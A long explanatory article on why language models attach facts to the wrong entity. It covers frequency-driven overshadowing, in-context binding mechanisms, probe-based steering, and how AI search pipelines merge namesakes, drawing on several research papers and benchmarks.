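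In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in natural training data. They asked OLMo-7b questions with two conditions and counted how often each combination occurred in its training text. The text mentioned male AI scientists 431 times and female ones not at all. When asked for famous homosexual marriages, the model included Barack and Michelle Obama. The text had 15,446 mentions of heterosexual marriages and 4,045 of homosexual ones. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity, the model replied "You are referring to Albert Einstein". The gap was smaller in that case, with 11,365 statements without a negation and 7,265 with one.

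The counts agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. They cover only five questions, and the paper does not compare these with questions the model answered correctly. The imbalance in the Einstein case is small, and models have trouble with negation in general. The count of zero for female AI scientists is also odd, because the model named Fei-Fei Li. Its training text must have contained something about her that the count missed.

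### Why frequency would have this effect

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as a side effect of generalisation, the ability to apply a learned pattern to new cases. A model that has seen the same answer after many similar prompts learns to ignore the differences between those prompts. This is usually efficient, but it fails when one of the differences affects the correct answer.

As evidence, they increased weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a model's parameters small and helps it generalise. The models then made more overshadowing errors. They also measured how far different training examples pushed the parameters in the same direction, which other researchers use as a sign of good generalisation. This agreement rose and fell with the hallucination rate as they varied P and L.

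A mathematical argument accompanies the experiments. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit for a model's expected error on popular statements. Leaving out constant factors, it has the form

training error + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m).

Here, complexity measures how easily the model could fit random noise, and δ is the permitted chance that the limit fails. Multiplying m, the number of popular statements, by a hundred makes the last term ten times smaller. The factor μ shrinks as L grows. More repetitions and a longer shared context therefore lower the limit, so the popular pattern should generalise better.

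This fits the experiments but does not prove that the model must get worse at rarer facts, because the limit applies only to errors on the popular statements. Extending it to rarer ones requires assuming that a pattern which generalises well also spreads to prompts where it is wrong. The derivation also relies on simplifying assumptions about the late stage of training, since the researchers could not calculate how the probabilities in a large model develop.

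### Suppressed or never learned?

R measures only the model's output, so it cannot show whether the model has learned the rarer fact and something else covers it up, as the word "overshadowing" suggests, or has not learned it at all. In one set of training examples, five unrelated events have "Dubai" as their location and a sixth, a toy maker's move from Paris to London, has "Istanbul". Because the locations are arbitrary, a model that had not yet memorised the sixth pairing could do no better than give the most common answer, "Dubai", and R would count that as overshadowing.

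A separate team's results make this explanation more plausible. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) also trained Pythia models from scratch on random tokens, but they measured the rate after every pass through the data. The rate climbed to nearly 100% early in training, then eventually fell to zero as the models learned the rare pairings and kept them apart from the popular ones.

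Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the training loss. If all statements are equally hard, then at a ratio of 5:1 the popular ones account for about five sixths of the loss at the start, so training improves the popular answers first. Once the model has learned them, most of the remaining loss comes from the rare statements, and training begins to correct those. The researchers suspect that large models never complete this second phase for many facts because their training data are so vast and varied, but they did not test this on a large model.

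As the errors disappeared, some attention heads in the models began to give much more weight to the distinctive token. When overshadowing increased, some of these heads dropped out of the part of the network that mattered for the answer. This agrees well with the account of recall as a sum, since a word that receives little attention can add little to any answer.

Other observations suggest that a model can contain the rarer fact and still give the wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model for an outstanding female AI scientist, it named Yoshua Bengio and added that he was "not female", so it evidently had the information that ruled him out. Huang and colleagues changed a model's answer from the popular one to the correct one by removing some of its internal connections, but they report this for selected prompts and give no overall success rate. CoDA, a method that Zhang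 and colleagues apply while the model is generating text, also recovers some of the rarer answers without further training.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different facts or for the same fact at different stages of training. A half-learned fact may affect the scores, but not enough for the correct answer to outscore a popular alternative.

### Do larger models overshadow more?

Larger models usually make fewer factual errors, so the claim that they overshadow more is surprising. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to compression. They think a larger model is better at finding common patterns and more readily absorbs rarer facts into them, even though it has room to store more of those facts.

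Part of the support comes from comparisons between different model families. In the 2024 fine-tuning experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 51.2% for Llama-2-7B on questions about places at a ratio of 10:1, and 30.4% for Pythia-410m. But these models differ in design and earlier training as well as in size. The Pythia family allows a fairer comparison, because its members share a design. On synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues obtained these rates:

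| Pythia model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The largest model has the highest average, but only by a few points, and it makes fewer of these errors than the smallest model at 50:1 and 100:1. Phi-2, a Microsoft model that also has about 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 88.7% on the same data. Two designs of equal size thus differ more than the smallest and largest Pythia models do. Popularity, by contrast, has a large effect in every row.

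The 2025 experiments found a steadier increase with size, but Huang and colleagues' larger models began to overshadow earlier in training and also recovered faster. A larger model could therefore look better or worse than a smaller one depending on when the researchers stop training and measure. Huang and colleagues' models also recovered faster when popularity was higher, although this may be due to the experiment's design. They kept the total amount of text fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare facts for the model to learn.

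The evidence for much larger models comes from single questions. Zhang and colleagues could not control the training data of such models, so they varied the wording of a prompt to GPT-4o. The prompt was based on Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. When a short version said that the cat was dead before it went into the box, GPT-4o correctly gave it a 0% chance of being alive. A longer version also said that the cat was dead at the start but described the contents of the box in more detail, and GPT-4o answered 50%. The longer text increases L, as the theory requires, but it also resembles the original thought experiment more closely, and that resemblance alone might trigger the 50% answer.

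The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. It named Kaplan, who is known for a different paper on scaling laws. The answer clearly conflates the two papers, joining one team's title to another team's author. The explanation that the words "scaling laws" outweighed the rest of the title is convincing. This example shows that a very large model can make the error. Testing whether size makes the error more likely would require asking models of several sizes about many papers with "scaling laws" in their titles and counting how often each one named Kaplan.

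## How does a model attach a fact to the wrong entity in a text it is reading?

A model can also attach a fact to the wrong entity when the fact is in the text it is reading. The faulty summary stating that the FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 used a date from its source but attached it to the wrong vaccine. A program writing such a summary can read the date in the source instead of recalling it from training, but it still has to match the date to the right vaccine.

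Researchers study this with simple texts, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The answer depends on binding, the model's internal link between an entity in the text and the attributes the text gives that entity. This Pete and this Ann exist only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned the link in training. It has to build the link in the vectors it computes while reading, then use it to answer. If either step fails, the model may name the wrong person.

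### Matching labels

In an early study, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. In their account, the model adds one label, called a binding ID, to the vectors for "Alice" and "France" and a different one to the vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose binding ID matches his.

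The researchers tested this by swapping the two countries' labels. They estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over many texts, then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's. Before the swap, a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters chose the right country at least 99% of the time. Afterwards it did so at most 3% of the time, because it matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. When they also swapped the people's labels, the original pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead made almost no difference.

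This intervention made the model conflate the facts. Both names and both countries were still in the model's vectors, and only the links between them had changed. Feng and Steinhardt also found that a model distinguishes two pairs less well when their labels are similar, which is one way the same error might happen without an intervention.

They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, though one question-answering task involved a different mechanism. Most of their experiments had only two pairs, so the results provide little evidence of how well the IDs work in a text with many entities.

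*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) adds that the vectors also encode the order of entities and attributes, and that changing this order information changes which attribute the model retrieves. On this view, Bob's label partly means "second in the list". This works well for two people, but with twenty the model must tell neighbouring positions apart.

### Three ways to find the answer

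*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists and found that models combine three mechanisms. One of these, the positional mechanism, finds an answer by its place in the list. If the question is about Ann and her clause comes second, the model takes the food from the second clause.

The lexical mechanism uses a word in the question, such as a name, to find the answer. While the model reads "Ann loves pie", attention copies information about Ann to the vector for "pie". When the question is "What does Ann love?", the model can find a food whose vector contains information about Ann.

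This can't work for "Who loves pie?", because "Ann" comes before "pie" and the vector for "Ann" can't include information from later words. In the reflexive mechanism, the model instead adds a pointer back to "Ann" to the vector for "pie" as it reads. To answer the question, the model finds "pie" and follows the pointer to "Ann".

In ordinary reading, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used. The researchers separated them with two prompts. The original was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They ran the model on both and copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each mechanism then predicts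 a different food:

| What the copied vector passes on | Result in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: "the second clause" | Joe's clause is second | jam |
| Lexical: "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | "pie" is in Pete's clause | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | The question is still about Tim | tea |

The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied vector contained the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which is not in the original list. If the vector had contained the finished answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it didn't. The model answered "cod" only when they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval.

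They repeated the swap with nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, and two of them did the full set of ten, which included stories about objects in boxes, musicians at a festival and entries in a Python dictionary. The lists had up to 20 groups. Each group was one clause, either a short one such as "Ann loves ale" or a longer one with three linked words.

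### Why the middle of a list is harder

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost completely when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups that none of the three mechanisms predicted, but these were clustered near the group the positional mechanism pointed to. If the copied vector pointed to the tenth group, for example, the model might answer from the ninth or eleventh.

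Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the result as a sum. The score of group i is

w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R respectively, and the three values of w are weights. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest around the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals one if the equation inside it is true and zero otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore supports i_P and the groups near it, while each of the other two supports a single group.

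Suppose, for example, that the right answer is in group 10, and the positional mechanism gives that group a score of 1.0 and groups 9 and 11 a score of 0.9 each. If these are the only candidates, softmax gives group 10 a probability of about 36%, so a program that samples from these probabilities will usually pick a neighbour. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 points to group 10's score, its probability rises to about 92%.

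The formula closely matched one Gemma model's probabilities, with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from zero to one. A version of the formula that assumed the model used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than assuming every group was equally likely.

The researchers got the 20% figure and the picks from neighbouring groups by making the mechanisms contradict each other, so the 20% is not a rate of correct answers and the picks are not ordinary mistakes. When they made the positional mechanism agree with one of the sharper ones, the model consistently gave the right answer. The experiments show a weakness that would matter if the lexical and reflexive mechanisms failed, but they don't measure how often that happens.

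Longer texts seem to make that failure more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. As the filler grew, the lexical mechanism had less influence and the positional one became less precise. At the greatest length, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long text. Varying the wording of the clauses did not change the results.

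### Two entities in one place

A model also stores information about neighbouring entities in the same vector, which makes them easier to confuse. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters. Each description implied a trait without naming it. George, for instance, watches raindrops and collects smooth stones, which implies that he is calm. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's vectors as input, to identify the traits. From the vectors in one character's description, the probe could identify both that character's trait and the previous character's.

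The model mostly keeps information about the current entity separate from information about the previous one, because it encodes them differently. Bogdan and Lindsey describe these encodings as separate slots. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vectors for Bob's sentence also contain the information that Alice is tall. But when the researchers altered that copy and asked which character was tall, the answer didn't change. Only altering the vectors for Alice's own sentence had an effect. The model does use the copy for questions about how neighbouring entities are related, such as who came after Alice.

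This arrangement fails when two people in a sentence share one object. After reading "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", a model should be able to answer that Bob prepares drinks. Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance, and larger open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often chose the wrong object. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where both names come after the object, so the model can store a separate link at each name.

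The newer models Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also usually answered the original version correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suspect that these models bind entities in a more sophisticated way, but they could not inspect the models' internals. So not all language models have this weakness, though many would still get this sentence wrong. The result also suggests that a source's wording can matter as much as its length, since writers often save space by letting two subjects share an object.

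### Right inside, wrong in the answer

A wrong answer can mean that the model never formed the right link, or that it formed the link and didn't use it. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tried to tell these apart in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each test listed eight nouns, each with an action word as its task, then added 64 random tokens as a distraction and ended with a question about one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs every time, so a model couldn't know from training which task belonged to which noun.

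Researchers trained a probe to predict the right task from the vector at the end of the question, then applied it to new tests that the model had got wrong. On average, the probe found the right task for about 32% of the wrong answers, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed tasks at random. The average covers 14 of the 16 models because the other two made too few mistakes to measure.

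To check that the probe wasn't just picking a recent word, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns in turn. The probe's prediction changed with the question and matched the right task at a rate well above chance. So in some of the errors, the model had formed the link but failed to use it. But the probe missed about two thirds of the wrong answers, where the link may have been absent or in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Results also varied widely by model, from 65% for OPT-1.3B to below chance for the two smallest.

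A model is more likely to be wrong when its answer differs from the probe's prediction, so a mismatch can serve as a warning. Mismatches identified errors better than the model's own confidence did, but not clearly better than entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers and can be computed without a probe.

The researchers also used the probe to change the answers. For each task, they averaged the model's vectors over examples in which that task was correct. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they moved the vector away from the average for the model's answer and toward the average for the probe's. This method, called steering, does not require anyone to know the right answer. They tested it on eight models with lists of six pairs and a longer distraction made to look like computer code:

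| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 94% |

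Accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points on average. Moving the vector the same distance in a random direction corrected far fewer errors, so most of the gain came from the probe's prediction. But steering also made some correct answers wrong. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it spoiled 36% of the correct answers and fixed 31% of the wrong ones, so accuracy rose only because the model had more wrong answers to begin with.

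The two strongest models gained almost nothing. In the earlier test with eight pairs, Qwen2.5-14B had already been right in 97.9% of cases and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct in 94.3%. OLMo-2-7B, the same model before instruction training, was right in only 68.7%. Simple lists are evidently not a serious problem for some small open models, let alone for much larger ones. The researchers had too few errors from the strong models to examine, so those errors may have other causes.

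The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which outside users of commercial chatbots don't have. The researchers also tried lists in which a later line replaced an earlier pairing, or in which a pairing applied only in one part of the text. When the model gave wrong answers about these lists, the probe did little better than guessing. Real documents often contain such changes, for example when they report that someone has left a job.

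### How models come to bind

A language model's binding mechanism must arise during training, because no one programs it in. Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch to study the conditions under which this happens, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Each input contained two entity-attribute pairs, followed by the entity being asked about. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The real inputs used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a model had to link each entity to the attribute that followed it.

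The researchers then swapped the internal labels of the two pairs, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done, and counted how often the model switched to the other attribute. A high rate means that the model uses binding IDs to answer. The rate was 100% when any token could be an entity in one input and an attribute in the next, but 44% when each token had only one of these roles during training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies.

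Li and Webb conclude that varied training data lead a model to develop binding IDs, because shortcuts based on particular words stop working. The model's design mattered much less. Even a network without attention scored 100%, although many researchers had considered attention important for this kind of processing.

Ordinary text is varied, but it also offers many shortcuts. Names nearly always refer to entities, and a model that knows Lionel Messi played for Barcelona can often guess the club in an article about him without working out what the article says. If the article is about a different Barcelona player, the same habit could lead the model to merge facts about the two. This would link reading errors to the frequency effects in knowledge learned during training, but Li and Webb deliberately excluded such associations by using random pairings, so the link is untested. They also caution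 that training large models is much more complicated than their experiments.

The kind of training data may matter as well as its variety. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applies Gur-Arieh and colleagues' swap to models trained only on text and to others also trained on images. The text-only models relied mainly on position, while those also trained on images mainly matched the content of the question. Matching by content should be more reliable in long inputs, because retrieval by position tends to fail when a list is longer than any the model saw in training.

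### From lists to ordinary text

Stories are closer to what people give a model to read, and two large models made few mistakes on short ones. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote templates for readable stories in which characters move objects between places. Each story ended with a question about where an object was. The hardest stories had four objects and four places. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both with about 70 billion parameters, answered nearly every question correctly at every level of difficulty.

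The researchers also recruited 48 people, who averaged 75.3% accuracy when they wrote the answer and 79.3% when they chose it from a list. Their accuracy fell as the stories became more complicated. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the participants had only 40 seconds to read and 15 seconds to respond. Among the Pythia models, accuracy rose with size from 53.5% to 89.6%. Replacing the objects with invented words made little difference, so the models were not relying only on which objects usually belong in which places.

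These stories are natural in style, but they are short and contain few entities. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model had to find a fact among 300 records (about 20,000 tokens). The researchers kept the length the same and varied the other records. When the other records had the same format but described different entities, a Claude model answered 88.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 96.7%. When the other entities had the same surname as the correct one, the two models scored 100% and 98.3%.

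Surprisingly, similar names did less harm than a similar format. This may be because the lexical mechanism can still use different first names when surnames match, whereas hundreds of records with the same layout are harder for any mechanism that depends on position. However, the difference for GPT-4.1 is under two percentage points, and records are still much more orderly than prose.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of dialogues, including one in which the summary swaps the speakers and another in which it links the wrong items from the conversation. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) lists cases in which a meeting assistant attributes a proposal or objection to the wrong participant. Facts in a transcript are hard to attach to the right entity because many people speak in turn about the same subject and refer to things as "this" or "that". *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented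 Agents* (2026) reports that agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can make a similar mistake and email the wrong Alex.

Most of the experiments on mechanisms also test single-word answers, while a summary or biography contains many facts. If a model retrieved each of 20 facts with 97.9% accuracy, as Qwen2.5-14B did in the list test, and the errors were independent, about 35% of its texts would contain at least one misplaced fact. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this figure only illustrates how a small error rate can add up.

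The experiments on binding mechanisms use entities with distinct names, which is their greatest difference from the cases in this field. If a prompt contains two people called Dick Hanley, the name in the question matches both, and the lexical mechanism provides no basis for choosing between them. The model must then rely on another detail, such as the word "swimmer", and bind every later "Hanley" or "he" to the right man. None of the studies of binding mechanisms tested this situation, although it is common when a search engine retrieves pages about namesakes.

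## What does search add to the problem?

A single article seldom discusses two people with the same name, but search results often do. When search engines only listed links, readers worked out for themselves which person each page was about, as Search Engine Journal points out. An AI search service leaves that work to a language model, which usually reads short extracts instead of whole pages. The service chooses these extracts through a series of automatic steps, and any step can lose the information that identifies the person in the question.

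### How a question loses its subject

Suppose two women named Ruth Calder have worked in a town called Elverby. One is a geologist who left the Elverby Institute in 2021, and the other was the finance director of the town council. Someone asks an AI search service, "Why did Ruth Calder, the geologist, leave Elverby?"

Many services first have a model rewrite the question as one or more short queries. Here the query might be "Ruth Calder Elverby resignation reason". This looks more like a news headline, so it may match more pages, but it omits the word "geologist", the only detail that distinguished the two women. It also changes a departure into a resignation.

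The service compares the query with passages that it cut from pages when it built its index. A local newspaper may introduce "Ruth Calder, the council's finance director" in its first paragraph and then call her "she" when it reports her resignation. If the page is cut between those two points, the passage about the resignation doesn't identify her. Some systems attach the page's title to every passage, but a title such as "Calder quits over missing money" would fit either woman.

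Next, the service scores the passages. One method counts the words that a passage shares with the query. Another compares meanings: an embedding model turns the query and the passage into vectors, q and p, and the service computes

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|).

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Texts about similar topics tend to score high even if they share no words. Many systems combine this method with word matching. In the table below, the word score is the share of the query's five words that occur in the passage. The meaning scores are invented, and the total is the sum of the two scores.

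| Passage | Word score | Meaning score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's news page: "Ruth Calder, head of geology, left the Elverby Institute in June 2021 after nine years." | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Newspaper: "She resigned after an audit found £40,000 missing from the Elverby flood fund." | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| University profile: "Since autumn 2021, Calder has studied glaciers in northern Norway." | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

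The newspaper passage ranks second, although it contains neither "Ruth" nor "Calder", because it explains why someone resigned. The total doesn't measure whether the "she" in the passage is the geologist. The ranking lists passages about both women together, ordered by how well they seem to answer the question.

The model then receives the three passages with an instruction to answer. Since the question is about one person, the natural answer is too: "Ruth Calder left the Elverby Institute in June 2021 after an audit found £40,000 missing from a flood fund. She has since studied glaciers in northern Norway." Every part of this answer has a source, but the institute's page gives no reason for the geologist's departure. A correct answer would have said that no reason was given.

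A stricter match on names wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tests three systems on questions about company filings, with 60 attempts each. All six confident falsehoods came from the system in which a model writes database queries that look people up by name, and each one conflated people with the same surname. The researchers deliberately chose surnames shared by at least two filers, so the count is a poor guide to how often this happens with ordinary questions. But the test does show that a database with exact records can return the wrong person's record.

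A system can also check whether a name is ambiguous before its main search. The program in *mimeo* (2026), which collects an expert's public work, first runs one web search and asks a model whether the name could refer to several notable people. If so, the user has to choose one. Without this check, the program might combine an economist's work with that of a basketball coach who has the same name. The check would help less with the two Ruth Calders, who may not be notable enough for one search to find both.

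Companies that build their own retrieval systems have the same problem. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) said it can be hard to tell whether two entries refer to one entity or to two with similar names. They also had trouble with abbreviations that mean different things in different documents.

### When a passage says only "she"

Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". In *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how much it affects retrieval and the resulting answers. They had GPT-4o-mini replace pronouns and abbreviations in documents with full names, then compared results for the original and rewritten texts.

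Replacing pronouns with names improved retrieval only slightly. The researchers measured retrieval on a scale from zero to one that rewards a system for ranking the right document near the top. They tested eight embedding models. The largest gain in the score for the first result was from 0.814 to 0.826, and the other models gained at most 0.007. The gains were clearer for models that average the vectors of all the tokens in a text. This makes sense, because each "she" replaced with a name shifts the average a little.

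Question answering improved more, at least on some tests. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.8% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and from 86.2% to 90.2% for the 7-billion version. Scores on a set of yes/no questions hardly changed. On SQuAD2.0, the larger Qwen model's score doubled from 0.40 to 0.80. Pronouns alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase. With the original texts, an 8-billion Llama model also scored lower on SQuAD2.0 than a 3-billion one, which suggests that the score depended partly on something other than comprehension, perhaps the form of the answers.

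In this experiment, GPT-4o-mini worked from the same text that the other models later read. The study therefore didn't cover passages that had been cut off from the name, as in the Elverby newspaper. In such cases, the rewriting would have to happen before the text is cut. Rewriting can also introduce a conflation. If the rewriting model replaces "she" with the wrong name, the error becomes part of the passage, and the model that writes the answer will have no way to detect it. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may interpret a pronoun differently than a person would.

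### Giving a model the right passages

Lee and colleagues tested the writing step alone by giving models passages that already contained the answers. Their dataset, AmbigDocs, starts from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that share a name. For each name, the researchers looked for the two 100-word passages about different entities that shared the longest run of identical words, considering only pairs whose longest run was four to nine words. A shorter run suggested unrelated subjects, and a longer one suggested near-copies.

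GPT-4 then wrote questions that the two passages answer differently. About two thirds of its first 1,500 passed automatic checks, and the researchers used these to train a smaller model to write the rest. They also searched the passages about other entities with the same name for more answers. The finished set has 36,098 questions about 102,624 entities, including people, places, buildings and records. One question asks for the artist of "Cherry Bomb", a title used by both the South Korean group NCT 127 and the American rapper Tyler, the Creator. About half the questions have two answers, and the rest have up to ten. Of the 100 examples the researchers read, four had a wrong answer and two had a passage that discussed more than one of the entities.

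AmbigDocs, a paper on questions about different people or things with the same name, sorts models' answers into five types: complete, partial, ambiguous, merged and no answer. One test question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 gave a complete answer, with both men's full names and dates. Mistral-7b gave a partial answer, with only Felix Grundy's dates. Llama2-13b's answer was ambiguous because it gave those same dates for "Senator Grundy" without saying which one. Llama2-7b merged the two men into one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

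The researchers tested four models on 7,220 questions and GPT-4, because of its cost, on 500. With only the relevant passages in front of them, the models gave these types of answer:

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7b | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama2-13b | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 7.7% |
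| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 3.1% |

The share of complete answers ranged from 7% to 39%, but about a fifth of every model's answers were merged. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 because it left out fewer entities, but it merged just as often. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced GPT-4's merged answers to 12.8% and raised its complete answers to 58.6%. The other models' merging rates changed by less than two percentage points.

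These rates come from a program that looks for certain words. As well as conflated answers, it counts an answer as merged if it correctly identifies one Grundy but gives the other's dates without a first name, which is unclear but may not be false. The program would also accept an answer that swapped the two men's dates, because all the right words would be there. Lee and colleagues checked 600 answers and found no such swap. On 500 answers, the program agreed with a human reader nearly as well as two human readers agreed with each other.

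With a single passage, GPT-4's output contained on average 86% of the words in the correct answer. With several passages about different subjects that share a name, this fell to 63%, and for GPT-3.5 it fell from 80% to 39%. The passages contained the necessary information in both cases, so much of the difficulty comes from handling several namesakes at once. Many answers were partial, however, so part of the drop comes from omitted facts rather than merged ones.

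Lee and colleagues also let a retrieval system find the passages. The questions had 2.9 answers on average, but the five passages the system returned included only 1.2 of those chosen for the dataset. A model given passages about only one Grundy can't merge him with the other. But nothing in those passages shows that there is another, so the model may give his dates in answer to a question about someone else.

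### What has changed with newer models

Those five models are now out of date. For a later test, *DeepAmbigQA*, researchers at Apple and the University of California, Santa Barbara, again used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages but wrote harder questions. One question is which films were directed by cast members of *City of God*, a title shared by films from 2002 and 2011. A model has to identify both films, look up their casts and then search for films each actor directed. Half of the 3,600 questions contain a shared name like this.

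*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 found 71% of the correct answers when names were unambiguous and 48% when names were shared. Of the answers it listed, 93% and 91% were correct, respectively. In 71% of its failures, the documents it retrieved lacked the needed information. In another 12%, the documents contained the information but GPT-5 reasoned about them incorrectly. When the researchers had GPT-5 expand and disambiguate the query before searching, the share of correct answers it found for questions with shared names rose by 13 percentage points.

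So GPT-5 mostly failed by overlooking namesakes. That is less harmful than merging them, but the scores can't rule out merging. The researchers pooled the correct answers for all entities sharing a name, so an answer might score well on accuracy even if it was vague about which film each name belonged to. The two question sets also differ in other ways, including the number of steps, so shared names may not explain the whole difference between 71% and 48%.

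### Concerts and idioms

Search systems can merge events as well as people. *Competency Questions as Executable Plans* (2026) describes a system that uses a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) to write about cultural events such as the Live Aid concerts. One record covered a career-defining performance in Philadelphia, and another covered an artist who used Concorde to appear at more than one venue. Evidence supported each part, but in some runs the model wrote about them as one continuous story. The records were separate in the database, so careful storage doesn't prevent a merger if the model gets several records at once and has to write a single paragraph.

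Search can also match a phrase to a page that explains two other phrases, each sharing a word with it. According to SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, a search for "milk the thunder meaning" produced an AI Overview with a link to an article about odd English expressions. The article never mentioned "milk the thunder", but it explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" in separate entries. For a system that matches words, this is a good result, because the page contains both "milk" and "thunder" and explains idioms. When SAN repeated the search, Google highlighted entirely different sources.

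SAN doesn't report the meaning that the overview gave, so the link is better evidence of mixing than the answer is. Another example in the article looks more like invention than mixing. An overview gave the meaning of "you can't lick a badger twice" as "you can't trick someone a second time". A Google spokesperson conceded that nonsensical searches were still likely to produce strange overviews.

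### Questions that assume an answer

Someone who types "milk the thunder meaning" implies that the phrase has a meaning. The searches in the Aachen and Munich cases likewise implied a suspension and a scam. Search Engine Journal conjectures that conflation is more likely when an event is unexplained. That is only an opinion, but related experiments show that the wording of a question can lead a model to a false answer.

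In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations that support the claim. The more strongly a request assumed the claim, the more often the models agreed with the claim, whether or not it was true.

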